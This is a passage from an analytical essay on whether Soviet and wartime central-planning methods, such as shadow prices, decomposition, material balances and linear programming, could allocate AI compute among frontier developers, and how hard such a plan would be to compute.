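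The same device fails if later units yield more than earlier ones. The program's solution could then include the more productive later units without the earlier ones that make them possible. This matters for AI if a training run with half the compute delivers much less than half the result.

Another remedy is to guarantee each developer a minimum. Reserving 20 units for Y when it yields 1.4 per unit lowers total yield by 2 points, or 0.1 for each unit reserved. This 0.1 is the shadow price of the guarantee. A planner who wanted to keep several developers in business, or to protect safety research, could use it to see how much yield would be lost by reserving each additional unit.

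### Shadow prices as planning prices

Kantorovich's 1939 monograph used his multipliers to find the best plan, and also to estimate how long a slightly different order would take and how much would be lost by departing from the plan. A planner could also use them to tell when two groups of machines should exchange work. If one group gave up less of part A for each extra unit of part B than the other did, the groups could produce more in total by specialising.

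In the compute example, the shadow prices provide a quick test for new projects. Suppose a third developer proposes a small project that needs 3 units of compute and 1 of power. At a shadow price of 1 point per unit for each, these resources are worth 4 points, so the planner should accept the project only if it yields more than 4. The developer can make this comparison without knowing anything about X or Y.

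Kantorovich wanted an entire economy to work this way. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), he argued that no authority could plan a large economy "up to the last nail" and that local managers needed prices to guide their own decisions. The aim was to "make profitable for them the decisions profitable for the system". Soviet planners had treated land, water and forests as free, but his calculations gave these resources positive values wherever they were scarce. He wrote to Gosplan, the state planning committee, proposing to reform the prices used in planning, and it replied that no reform was necessary.

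According to Gardner, Kantorovich later renamed the multipliers "objectively determined valuations", mainly for political reasons. "Objectively" distanced them from Western theories that based value on subjective preferences, and "valuations" avoided confusion with value in Marx's sense. The valuations are objective only in the sense that they follow mathematically from the resources, the recipes and the chosen yields. If a planner doubled the points given to safety research, the shadow price of compute could change even if the supply of chips stayed the same.

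Kantorovich also acknowledged that an industry that adopted shadow prices would clash with neighbouring industries, because Soviet enterprises were judged on results measured in actual prices. A compute planner would have the same difficulty if developers could rent chips abroad at market rates. A developer facing a shadow price above the market rate would rent abroad, and one facing a lower price would have reason to resell its allocation.

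### Sending prices or sending quotas

So far we have assumed that the planner knows every project's recipe. But developers know far more about their own projects than the planner does, and they might refuse to reveal research plans to an authority that also deals with their rivals. Decomposition methods divide the calculation between a centre and its units. Each unit keeps the details of its own work and exchanges only short messages with the centre.

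Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method in 1960 in which the centre sends out prices. To divide compute, the centre would announce prices for a chip-hour and a unit of power. Each developer would work out its best plan at those prices, within limits that only it knows, such as its staff and data. It would then report how much compute and power the plan needs and how many points the plan would yield. The centre would combine all the proposals so far into the best feasible mix, calculate new shadow prices from that mix and send them out. The process would end when no developer could offer a proposal that improved the mix.

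Suppose neither developer in the example can run more than 60 units of its project. The planner starts with prices of zero, so both propose the full 60. X's developer asks for 120 units of compute and 60 of power, and Y's developer asks for 60 of each. The planner finds the best feasible mix, which is two-thirds of X's proposal and one-third of Y's, or X = 40 and Y = 20. The new prices of compute and power are both 1. Neither developer can profit from any proposal at these prices, so the calculation stops.

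Prices alone cannot settle the final step. At prices of 1 and 1, both projects break even at any size, so X's developer has no reason to choose 40 units over 10 or 60. The planner has to tell it to carry out two-thirds of its proposal. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* (1964) shows that in many cases no set of prices will lead a company's divisions, deciding independently, to the plan that is best for the whole company.

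The Hungarian economist János Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták reversed the messages in *Two-Level Planning* (1963), written when researchers in Hungary had begun using mathematical programming to plan several branches of industry. In their method, the centre sends each unit a quota of every shared resource, and the unit replies with its own shadow prices. A compute planner would tell each developer how many chip-hours and how much power it may use. The developer would find its best plan within the quota and report how many points one more unit of each resource would add. The planner would then shift resources towards the developers that reported the highest values.

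A simplified version of this, starting from an equal division, shows how the replies can mislead:

| Round | Quota for X (compute, power) | Prices X's developer reports | Quota for Y (compute, power) | Prices Y's developer reports | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 30 | 1.5, 0 | 50, 30 | 0, 2 | 135 |
| 2 | 60, 25 | 0, 3 | 40, 35 | 0, 2 | 145 |
| 3 | 60, 35 | 1.5, 0 | 40, 25 | 0, 2 | 140 |

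After the first round, the planner follows the reported prices and moves compute to X and power to Y, and the total rises. X's developer then runs short of power and values it at 3 points per unit, while Y's developer values it at 2. The planner moves 10 units of power back, expecting to gain 10 points, but the total falls by 5 because X's developer can use only 5 of those units before it runs out of compute again. Kornai and Lipták's actual procedure dampens such swings by averaging over earlier rounds. It approaches the best plan but may need infinitely many rounds to reach it, whereas Dantzig and Wolfe's method finishes in a finite number.

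*Two Linear Decentralized Procedures* (Lacaze, 1978) avoids the main difficulty of the Hungarian method by using each price only within the range where it is valid. Its procedures also let units propose new processes at each step, drawn from projects that are often not well specified. That would suit AI research, because developers can rarely list all their experiments in advance.

*A Quantity-Quantity Algorithm for Planning under Increasing Returns to Scale* (Cremer, 1977) describes a planning procedure that uses no prices. The central planner proposes quotas, and firms reply with production programmes they could carry out. The procedure converges to the best overall plan even when doubling a firm's inputs more than doubles its output. A compute planner might need such a procedure for large training runs, because the value of one more chip-hour can be a poor guide to the value of a million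 more.

All of these methods assume that developers answer truthfully, even though their answers determine how much compute they get. The methods also remained largely theoretical. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud published two models of decentralised planning. *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning* (Andreff, 2026) reports that neither influenced French planning or the reforms in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

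### Would full automation change the answer?

McAllester asks whether a fully automated economy would be inherently centrally planned, or whether efficiency would still require competing agents. He assumes the objective is to maximise consumption, weighted by market prices. Consumers never buy some goods, such as engines that go only into cars, so these have no market price. In his version of Kantorovich's result, a plan is optimal exactly when the planner can give such goods shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

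A competitive market should also meet these conditions, because firms enter profitable lines of business and leave unprofitable ones. McAllester concludes that such central optimisation is "essentially equivalent" to a free market of profit-seeking agents. He also writes that Kantorovich generally gets credit for showing that decentralised production is the most efficient. Applied to compute, the argument would favour letting AI agents or developers bid for chips, even if a central system could in principle direct them all.

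The theorem supports the equivalence but not the stronger claim. It describes an optimum that a planner could also reach, and in the two-project example the planner found the prices by solving the central problem. The right prices also don't ensure the right decisions, because developers who break even at every size still need someone to tell them how much to do. Kantorovich drew nearly the opposite political conclusion. In 1939 he wrote that most of his problems did not arise under capitalism, and in 1975 he still considered the methods closer in spirit to a socialist economy.

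Several of McAllester's premises also fit AI development poorly, and he acknowledges some of the difficulties. His model uses linear processes, although he expects real ones to be nonlinear. His test of optimality considers only small changes, so a plan can pass it without being the best available. For example, suppose a training run yields nothing with less than 50 units of compute and 200 points with 50 or more. If a plan gives the run no compute, the run would look unprofitable because its first unit would yield nothing, even if moving 50 units to it would greatly raise the total.

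The objective is another weak point. McAllester notes, but sets aside, that market prices give rich consumers more influence than poor ones. Market prices may also leave out the reasons for planning compute, such as national security or the risks of automated AI research. A planner with different aims can replace market prices with its own yields, and the duality theorem will still hold. The shadow prices will then reflect those aims rather than what customers would pay, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a market in compute.

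The result is also static. McAllester observes that a real economy would have to move towards the optimum step by step, remeasuring prices and tolerating profits and losses along the way. With the stock of AI compute tripling in a year, the optimum would keep changing.

Finally, in the model, every process takes prices as given, and none is large enough to gain by influencing them. The five frontier developers together use around half of the world's AI compute, so any of them could push up the price by bidding for more, or hold chips back from a rival. A market with so few buyers may not reach the prices that make the two systems equivalent.

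## What happened when governments planned with these methods?

The Soviet Union divided materials among its factories for about six decades, mostly by hand and without Leontief's tables or Kantorovich's programs. The United States rationed metals during the Second World War, several years before Dantzig devised the simplex method. In both countries, officials already had their own procedures when they began using the mathematics as an aid. There is therefore plenty of evidence about central allocation but much less about optimal plans.

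### How Gosplan balanced materials

Gosplan drew up a material balance for each important product, with its sources on one side and its uses on the other. If the uses came to more than the sources, officials had to find more of the product or cut somebody's allocation. An invented balance for high-bandwidth memory, in thousands of stacks, shows the choices they faced:

| Sources | Stacks | Uses | Stacks |
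|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 900 | 120,000 accelerators at 8 each | 960 |
| Imports | 50 | Spares and testing | 40 |
| Opening stock | 50 | Closing reserve | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | Total | 1,100 |

The plan is 100,000 memory stacks short. Officials could order the memory makers to produce 100,000 more, but these would need extra wafers, chemicals and electricity, so their balances would have to change too. Or officials could lower the norm, the official figure for how much of an input a product needs, from eight stacks per accelerator to seven. Uses would then fall to 980,000, and the account would balance without changes to the others. But if each accelerator actually needs eight stacks, the 840,000 set aside for accelerators are enough for only 105,000 of them.

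Herbert Levine, an American economist who studied Soviet supply planning in the 1950s, found that planners preferred remedies such as tighter norms for material use because they set off no further corrections. Some of the tighter norms were realistic, since some factories did waste material, but planners could not easily tell which factories those were.

John Michael Montias, another American economist, pointed out in 1959 that carrying each correction back through the supply chain would have meant working out Leontief's series by hand. Planners rarely had time for more than a round or two. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a data scientist's account that draws on Michael Ellman's book *Planning Problems in the USSR* (1973), reports that they typically adjusted a product's direct suppliers but not the suppliers' suppliers.

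How much this matters depends on how closely industries are linked. Suppose each round of inputs is 0.55 times as large as the one before, as in the simulated economies described earlier. If planners raise a target and adjust only the direct suppliers, that one round covers 70% of the extra output the economy needs. Two rounds cover 83%, and five cover 97%. In the earlier example of accelerators and memory, one round covered 98% of the stacks. Planners could therefore stop early with little harm when planning AI hardware, but not when planning steel, coal and machinery.

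Soviet plans contained shortages from the start. According to *Material Balances*, an encyclopedia entry on the planning system, planners kept scarce goods from lower-priority sectors, mostly those that served consumers, instead of raising prices. Households thus bore the effects of many planning errors, while steelworks and arms factories more often got what they needed. Kantorovich credited the system with the country's industrialisation and its war economy, both of which the priorities favoured.

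Soviet statisticians compiled an early "chessboard" table of the economy in the 1920s, before Leontief's work in America, and a full modern input-output table for 1959. Planners used such tables mainly to compare broad variants of future plans, for example to estimate how much steel the country would need if it invested more. They still worked out the annual orders by hand with material balances, because a table with fewer than a hundred industries was too coarse to specify which grade of steel a factory would receive. The tables also grouped output by product, whereas Gosplan sent its orders to ministries, and one ministry's factories could make goods from several of the tables' industries.

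### Where the Soviet Union used linear programming

One of the few recorded savings comes from the Egorov railway-car plant in Leningrad, where cutting sheet metal had left huge amounts of scrap. According to Gardner, managers there used Kantorovich's method to halve the scrap. But steel plants in the region relied on that scrap, and the Leningrad party summoned Kantorovich on suspicion of sabotaging the economy. The military rescued him because it needed him for its atomic programme.

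Wasting less metal was clearly good for the country, but no one had revised the steel plants' plans, which still assumed the old amount of scrap. A planner who improved one part of the system also had to revise the plans for the parts connected to it.

Later applications were mostly in transport and related problems, according to Gardner. Transport suits the method unusually well because the objective, minimising the total distance freight travels, is easy to agree on, and the planner can read distances off a map instead of asking factory managers. For the same reasons, people could solve such problems fairly well without linear programming. In 1930 the Soviet transport planner A. N. Tolstoi published a method for reducing freight distances and solved a railway problem with 10 origins and 68 destinations by hand. Modern software has confirmed that his solution, at 395,052 kiloton-kilometres,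 was the best possible.

Cement is a similar case. *Soviet Planning and Spatial Efficiency*, a study of the industry's shipments, found that its marketing organisation wasted very little transport even before linear programming existed. It did so even though railway rates encouraged long hauls and buyers had to pay the freight wherever their cement came from. The study suggests that the same may be true of other uniform goods, such as coal and lumber. If so, the planners who adopted linear programming for freight had little waste left to cut.

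Steel offered more scope, because mills differed in which products they made well. According to *Optimizing things in the USSR*, about 60,000 customers ordered some 10,000 types of product from 500 producers. The planners had to decide which mill should make each product and, in a harder version of the problem, how far to ship it. This is Kantorovich's plywood problem on a much larger scale, with mills in place of peeling machines. The account reports that the planners had modest success in improving the efficiency of some industries, but gives no percentage for steel.

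In his Nobel lecture, Kantorovich listed the long-term planning of some industries and the location of crops among the large-scale applications of these methods. But he called many applications "episodical", meaning that they had not become regular or formed a system. He said that nobody had yet found an effective and generally acceptable form for the most ambitious use, national planning.

### The programme for a whole economy

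Kantorovich's supporters had hoped for much more. From the 1960s the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow developed a programme for the "optimal functioning" of the socialist economy. Planners at the top would calculate the best use of resources in broad terms and derive prices from it. Ministries and then enterprises would make their own decisions by maximising profit at the prices set by the level above. The aim for the whole system was to make people as satisfied as possible.

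The programme had support at first. Katsenelinboigen (1986), who drew on fifteen years of taking part in this work, explained in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* that mathematics appealed to leaders who wanted a more efficient economy but didn't want to share power. A market would have required them to give up control over appointments, and computers seemed to offer similar gains without giving up that control. The state paid for research institutes, computer centres and university departments. By his estimate, it trained about 100 doctors and 1,000 candidates (holders of a lower research degree) in mathematical economics, which was about 5% of all Soviet economists with such degrees.

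Gosplan was hostile throughout, according to Katsenelinboigen. Under pressure from above, it opened a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s, but about ten years later made it part of another department. Its journal, *Planovoe Khoziaistvo*, published ten articles under the heading of mathematical methods in 1972, eight in 1977 and two in 1979, and then dropped the heading. In 1983 Konstantin Chernenko, soon to be the Soviet leader, attacked the Institute in a speech on ideology.

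Katsenelinboigen concluded that the methods had no significant effect on the Soviet economy and did not stop its growth from slowing. He had taken part in the work and later emigrated, which might have inclined him to judge it harshly, but he still believed in the mathematics and argued that a reformed economy would need it. Kantorovich reached a similar but more cautious conclusion while working in Moscow.

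Statistical forecasting, which involves no optimisation, had more influence on long-range planning. Forecasters began applying it to the Soviet economy in the late 1960s. They found that growth could not keep depending on adding workers and capital, and that Soviet output per person would not overtake America's by the 1990s. Some conservative planners objected to forecasting in principle, because they saw a plan as an order and a forecast as a mere extension of past trends.

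### Hungary's trial

Hungary was smaller, and its planning office was more receptive. Kornai and his colleagues began with programs for single industries and had completed three by the mid-1960s. Encouraged by the results, they prepared programs for forty sectors as part of the 1966–70 plan. They also built a model of the entire economy, based on Kornai and Lipták's two-level planning, and began experimental calculations with it.

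The calculations never replaced ordinary planning. In January 1968, with the five-year plan less than half complete, Hungary introduced an economic reform that abolished compulsory output targets for most enterprises. Planners could still use a central program to inform large investments, but they no longer issued detailed orders that it could improve. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what two-level planning would have achieved if officials had implemented its results.

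Kornai later wrote in his memoir, *By Force of Thought*, that he had come to regard the model he built with Lipták as a description of what perfect central planning would require. The centre would need clear and consistent aims, and the sectors would have to send it accurate information. His experience in the planning office had convinced him that neither condition held. He also accepted the argument of Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, that no centre can gather all the knowledge held by people in an economy. His judgment carries some weight because he had good reason to want his own method to work.

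### American metals in the Second World War

The United States started with priority ratings, which military buyers attached to each order. Suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. The ratings ranked orders but did not limit their total. Each agency wanted the best rating for its own work, and by 1942 so many orders had the top A-1 ratings that suppliers could not tell which were urgent. Officials added AA ratings above them, with AAA for emergencies, but agencies had the same reason to seek these.

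The government had also signed contracts for more than could be built with the available metal. In July 1942 the Maritime Commission cancelled an order for 200 Liberty ships because there was too little steel, although the contractor, the New Orleans boatbuilder Andrew Higgins, was already building the shipyard. Economists at the War Production Board, the agency in charge of industrial mobilisation, calculated that the military's goals for 1943 were impossible. After a bitter dispute, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the goals from about $93 billion to about $80 billion.

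Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, announced the Controlled Materials Plan that November. It began in the second quarter of 1943 and took full effect in July. The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Claimant agencies, such as the Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and an office for civilian needs, asked their main contractors for bills of materials, which list the metal that goes into each product. Every quarter the agencies added up these needs and submitted the totals to the Board, which compared them with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity of each metal. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed on shares to their subcontractors. A contractor could order metal from a mill only against its allotment.

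The bills of materials served as technical coefficients, so the plan resembled an input-output calculation with three rows. It also gave manufacturers their metals in the right proportions, which ratings could not do. Suppose two designers of accelerators share 800 memory stacks and 100 units of packaging capacity, and each accelerator needs eight stacks and one unit of packaging. With priority ratings, each supplier serves whichever order it happens to receive first:

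| | Memory stacks | Packaging | Accelerators completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer A | 600 | 40 | 40 |
| Designer B | 200 | 60 | 25 |
| Total | 800 | 100 | 65 |

Designer A has memory left over and designer B has packaging left over. If the planner gives each designer eight memory stacks for every unit of packaging, the same supplies are enough for 100 accelerators, however it divides them between the two.

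The plan could leave out most goods because almost every weapon contained at least one of the three metals. A tank factory without steel could not use much labour, rubber or machine time either, so limiting the metal also limited demand for other inputs. But shortages of some components, such as valves, bearings and engines, could still hold up production when metal was available, and the Board had to schedule some of these separately.

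The quarterly timetable also helped. Most designs and factories stayed the same over three months, so current bills of materials were a good guide to what manufacturers would need. If an estimate was wrong, the Board could correct it in the next quarter, whereas Soviet annual plans had to hold for a full year.

The agencies also shared the goal of winning the war. They argued constantly about shares, but the Joint Chiefs could rank the military programmes, and the government had already stopped civilian car production. As the main customer, the government could also match demand to supply by cancelling its own orders. Fixed allotments improved the agencies' behaviour too. Under the ratings, the Navy lost nothing by calling every ship urgent. Once it had a fixed amount of steel, any excess it gave to one shipyard left less for the others. It could still exaggerate its total needs to the Board.

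The plan deserves only part of the credit for wartime production, and how much it added to output is harder to establish. American arms production had already grown enormously under the old system, and it peaked in November 1943, only four months after the plan took full effect. By then new mills had made aluminium plentiful, and the cut in military goals had removed some of the excess demand that had made the ratings useless. The plan was clearly better than the old system at matching orders to metal, and the government thought well enough of it to revive it in 1951 for the Korean War.

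For AI hardware, the obvious counterparts to the three metals are advanced logic, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. A planner could use published chip designs as bills of materials and revise the allotments every quarter, but would need to plan two or three quarters ahead because months pass between ordering memory and shipping a chip. An agreed purpose would be much harder to find, because frontier developers compete for the same customers, whereas the Army and Navy were parts of one government at war.

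### Project SCOOP

After the war, the US Air Force tried to plan with the new mathematics. Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs) began in 1947 under Marshall Wood, with Dantzig as chief mathematician. The planners wanted to calculate what a war plan would require from the Air Force, such as crews, training, fuel and spare parts, and from civilian industry.

Air Force planners intended to use Leontief's method for industry. The Air Force helped pay for a much more detailed table of the American economy in 1947, with about 450 industries. Planners could use it to check whether the country could make enough steel or electricity for a war plan. The Air Force also had to make choices within its own ranks, such as whether to send a trained pilot into combat or keep him as an instructor who could train several more. Planners could use Dantzig's linear programs to compare such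 alternatives over time.

Computers were far too weak to solve linear programs of the size the Air Force needed. One of the first that SCOOP solved electronically, an aircraft deployment problem with 48 equations and 71 unknowns, took 18 hours in the early 1950s. So for practical planning, the staff used a simpler procedure they called the triangular model. They listed activities so that each one depended only on those above it. The number of combat missions determined the number of crews, the crews determined the trainees, and the trainees determined the instructors and training aircraft. A clerk or a simple machine could work down the list once and get a consistent plan.

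This procedure gave up the optimisation that the project was named after. Officers still had to choose the missions and methods themselves, and used the calculation only to work out what their choices would require. Even so, the Air Force could test several war plans in the time it had once needed for one. The Defense Department stopped funding the input-output research in 1953, partly because businessmen and some members of the new Eisenhower administration associated it with a planned economy.

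### Why the plans fell short

The Soviet economy was too large to plan in full detail, so planners concentrated on the most important goods, about 10,000 by one account, and left out many smaller ones that factories also needed. *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes factories standing idle for months because they lacked an input that nobody had planned centrally. Planners also grouped together products that were not interchangeable, so they might balance the total tonnage of steel tubes while some types piled up and others ran short. Faster computers could have reduced these errors by letting planners keep more products separate.

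Bad data would have been a problem however powerful the computers were. Kantorovich complained in his Nobel lecture that the figures for a model often contained large errors, or did not exist because nobody had needed them before. A Soviet researcher quoted in the same account spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% modelling. Data on what consumers wanted were worse than data on production. Prices were also unreliable because administrators had set them without regard to scarcity, so minimising cost could mean using more of a good that was scarce but officially cheap.

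Some of the errors were deliberate. Managers expected high targets, so they asked for more inputs than they needed and reported less capacity than they had, according to *Material Balances*. They also chose what to make based on how the plan measured output. Planners counted tubes by weight, so mills preferred thick ones, which were easier to make, and thin ones were always scarce. Similarly, American agencies inflated priority ratings because each gained by exaggerating the urgency of its own orders.

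Katsenelinboigen admitted that the theorists of optimal planning had assumed enterprises would report truthfully. A group under Alexander Lerner at a Moscow institute for control theory tried to design rewards for honest reports. When Lerner applied to emigrate to Israel, he lost his job and the research made little further progress.

That was a political failure, and there were others. Linear-programming plans for the cement industry included closing plants that were inefficient or too far from their customers, but officials kept them open. A better algorithm would not have helped, because the planners lacked the authority to close a factory. Supporters of the programme also had little influence over official prices.

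The remaining weakness was slow adaptation to new products. A linear program can choose only among the processes entered in its table, and planners could not allocate materials to a product that did not exist yet. Neither planners nor factories had much incentive to invent one. *Optimizing things in the USSR* gives this as the reason the Soviet economy stayed focused on steel, coal and cement while Western countries moved into plastics and microelectronics. Kantorovich acknowledged part of the difficulty, saying that estimates of a new technology's direct results missed part of its contribution to technical progress and that new ideas were needed to value it.

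The Controlled Materials Plan largely avoided this weakness because it divided metals a few months at a time among weapons that had already been designed. A plan for dividing research compute would be more vulnerable to it because developers can rarely list their experiments in advance.

### The defence that nobody tried it

Supporters of optimal planning can fairly reply that the Soviet Union never adopted it. The country ran on material balances and administrative prices, and the optimal planners worked only in narrow areas where they had to accept those prices. Their proposals would have removed some of the faults people blame on planning. For example, if thin tubes had been a separate product in the linear program, their scarcity would have given them a high shadow price, and a mill that maximised profit at that price would have had a reason to make them.

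This defence is strongest against the claim that Soviet shortages refute Kantorovich's mathematics, but it does not show that a full trial would have succeeded. The high price for thin tubes would have been right only if the mills had told planners the truth about what they could produce, and useful only if officials had let the mills act on it. *Optimizing things in the USSR* concludes that the programme would have failed even if the government had adopted it. Its reasons include the amount of calculation, poor data, economies of scale that a linear model ignores and the difficulty of agreeing on an objective.

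Kantorovich published his method in 1939, and by the 1960s its supporters had institutes, computers and the favour of some political leaders. Over the next twenty years, they could not get Gosplan to use it for the national plan. Katsenelinboigen wrote that where people did build practical models, the existing system rejected them like "a foreign body". He thought the theory might have done more good by improving planners' intuition, for instance by showing them how charging rent for natural resources would affect prices and taxes. But the planners' training mainly covered setting up and solving particular problems, so few of them learned to use the theory that way.

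## Is dividing compute a small enough problem to calculate?

Kantorovich's supporters hoped that computers would work out an optimal plan for the whole Soviet economy. In the essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated that computing one such plan would take about a thousand years, even on a computer much faster than those available then. Solvers have improved greatly since, and dividing compute is a far smaller problem than planning a national economy.

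### Why a national plan would take a thousand years

Shalizi started from the economist Alec Nove's figure of 12 million products in the Soviet Union in 1983, which counts each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. In a linear program, each product's output is a variable that the planner chooses. In 2012, a desktop computer running good commercial software could solve a problem with that many variables in minutes.

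But the plan also has to say where the goods are, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand locations, a number Shalizi thought very conservative, 12 million variables become 12 billion. The best guarantee he knew of made the number of arithmetic steps proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of variables, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, the work grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as many steps. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve the smaller problem in one second. The larger one would then take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

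He considered several ways to reduce the computation. Raising the allowed error from one in a million to one in a thousand only halves the work, because the error enters the formula through a logarithm. Splitting the economy into separate problems doesn't work, because every industry needs labour and other shared inputs.

Calculating only the prices and leaving the rest to enterprises, as Kantorovich's supporters had proposed, would not have helped, because as far as anyone knew, finding the optimal prices was as hard as finding the plan itself. Shalizi cited Robert Axtell's result that traders bargaining in pairs approach equilibrium prices in about n² steps, much faster than any central method Shalizi knew. But the equilibrium they approach depends on the order in which they trade, and bargaining in pairs is a market rather than central planning.

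### What solvers can do now

The exponent of 3.5 is out of date. Theorists now have algorithms that solve a linear program in roughly the time it takes to multiply two matrices of the same size (Song and Zhang, *A Matrix Lee–Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming*, 2026). The best known exponent for matrix multiplication was about 2.37 in late 2025 (*Optimization in Theory and Practice*, 2025). OpenAI has since proved that it is at most 2.25, a result that Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues set out in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026). With this exponent, a problem a thousand times larger takes 5.6 million times as long, which would cut Shalizi's thousand years to 65 days. But this is a theoretical guarantee, and practical solvers work differently.

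The main practical advance has been running first-order methods on GPUs. The older simplex and interior-point methods repeatedly solve large systems of equations, which is difficult to divide among a GPU's thousands of small processors. First-order methods mostly multiply the table of coefficients by lists of numbers, which GPUs do quickly. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) describes the most widely used of these methods, primal-dual hybrid gradient.

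The solver starts with a trial plan and trial prices. In each round, it expands the projects that yield more than their resources cost at those prices and shrinks the others. It then raises the prices of overused resources and lowers those of underused ones, though never below zero. In the earlier example with two projects, it would approach X = 40 and Y = 20, with both prices at 1. The solver finds the plan and the prices together, so a planner who wanted only the prices would need the same amount of computation.

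In mid-2025, Lu and Yang wrote that solvers on ordinary processors struggled with billions of variables. Their GPU solvers were several times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial package, on medium and large problems when moderate accuracy was enough. Gurobi's interior-point method was still better at high accuracy. A newer GPU solver was 7 to 11 times faster than its predecessor on standard tests, as Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) reported in *cuPDLPx*. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *D-PDLP*, then divided a single problem among several GPUs, and Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, extended this to many machines. Their results include:

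| Problem | Variables | Constraints | GPUs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping goods through warehouses (synthetic) | 13.6 billion | 2 million | 76, mostly older models | 32 minutes |
| Lower bound on a tour of 100 million stars | 1.2 billion | 163 million | 8 | 10 minutes |
| Classifying clicks on advertisements | 259 million | 150 million | 8 | 10 hours |
| Supplying a large retailer (synthetic) | 201 million | 2.2 million | 1 | 3 minutes |
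| Locating heat sources, easier version (synthetic) | 32 million | 16 million | 8 older models | 8 hours |
| Locating heat sources, harder version (synthetic) | 32 million | 16 million | – | Not solved |

An earlier solver had needed 21 hours on ordinary processors for the star problem. The shipping problem has more variables than Shalizi's national plan, yet it took about half an hour. But it is unusually easy for its size. It has many variables because it covers 34 goods, 20,000 factories for each good and 20,000 warehouses, but each variable appears in only about three constraints. A national plan would need a balance for every product in every location, or about 12 billion constraints, over 70 times as many as any problem in the table. Shalizi's thousand years is no longer a good estimate, but these results do not show that anyone could solve the problem he described.

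The heat-source problems also show that size is a poor guide to difficulty. Some kinds of linear program are known to be easier than others. Mathematicians still don't know whether they can solve every linear program in a number of steps that depends only on how many variables and constraints it has, and not on the size of the numbers in it. According to *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians have had such a method since 1985 for sending one good through a network at the lowest cost. Shipping one type of accelerator from packaging plants to data centres is a problem of this kind.

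### How large is a compute plan?

A planner dividing compute would have to decide how much of each chip type, at each site and in each period, every developer may use for each purpose. The number of variables is the product of these five counts. The coarse plan below uses the five frontier developers and Gan's three uses (serving customers, capabilities research and safety research), and the other counts are assumptions:

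| | Coarse plan | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 20 |
| Chip types | 10 | 30 |
| Sites | 100 | 500 |
| Periods in a year | 4 quarters | 52 weeks |
| Uses | 3 | 10 |
| **Variables in the compute plan** | **60,000** | **156 million** |
| Variables in a national plan with the same periods | 48 billion | 624 billion |

Shalizi's 12 billion variables cover a single period, so the last row multiplies them by 4 and by 52. The coarse compute plan is 800,000 times smaller than the national one, and the detailed compute plan is 4,000 times smaller. The variable counts for both compute plans are, if anything, too high, because most sites have only a few types of chip.

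The coarse plan would have been easy even in 2012, when a desktop computer could handle 200 times as many variables in minutes. The detailed plan has fewer variables than the retail problem that Deza and colleagues solved in three minutes on one GPU. It might take longer to solve if its constraints were more awkward, but a weekly plan leaves plenty of time. Adding chip production would make little difference, since only a few firms work at each stage.

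Scheduling individual jobs would make the plan grow very quickly. Suppose the developers run 100,000 jobs a week and the planner decides which of 500 sites runs each job in each hour. One week's plan would then have 8.4 billion variables, close to Shalizi's figure for a whole economy.

Network layout is harder to calculate because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data, so it matters which of them are close together. Placing 256 items in 256 positions takes only 65,536 variables if each placement can be scored separately. If the score depends on how far apart the items are, the linear version needs a variable for each possible pair of placements, or about 2.1 billion. Deza and colleagues solved a problem of this size in 12 minutes on eight GPUs. With 512 items, there would be about 16 times as many pairs, and large data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

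A planner has little reason to go into this much detail. Like the officials who ran the Controlled Materials Plan, a compute planner could set only broad allotments, such as chips by site and month, and leave job schedules and layouts to developers and data-centre operators.

### Whole clusters and start-up costs

A linear program treats chips as divisible, so its best plan may give a project 37% of a cluster. But a large training run needs many chips wired together, so the planner may have to assign the whole cluster or none of it. Starting a project can also have a fixed cost, such as the cost of moving its data or adapting its software to another type of chip. Shalizi compared such costs to the cost of a scheduled flight, which needs fuel and pilots however empty the plane is.

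To represent these choices, the planner needs variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose there are 100 units of compute and three projects, each of which yields nothing unless it gets all the compute it needs:

| Project | Compute needed | Yield | Yield per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 66 | 1.10 |
| Q | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| R | 50 | 48 | 0.96 |

The linear program's solution is P and four-fifths of Q, for 106 points. But four-fifths of Q is worthless, and dropping it leaves 66 points. The best plan that can be carried out is Q and R, for 98 points, even though it leaves out P, which has the highest yield per unit.

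Shadow prices mislead here as well. In the linear program, an extra unit of compute is worth 1 point. At that price, P makes a profit of 6 and R makes a loss of 2, so a planner following prices would choose P and reject R. In reality, the next nine units of compute add nothing, and the tenth adds 18 points because P and Q then fit together.

Three projects have eight combinations to check, but 50 projects have more than 10¹⁵. Solvers use a method called branch-and-bound to avoid checking most of them. The solver first ignores the yes-or-no requirement and solves the linear version. It then takes a project with a fractional share, such as Q, and solves the problem twice more, first with Q left out and then with Q fully included. These solutions set upper limits of 104.4 points for any plan without Q and 105 points for any plan with it. The solver keeps dividing the problem into branches this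 way and drops any branch whose limit is no higher than the score of the best workable plan found so far. In bad cases, the number of branches still grows exponentially with the number of projects.

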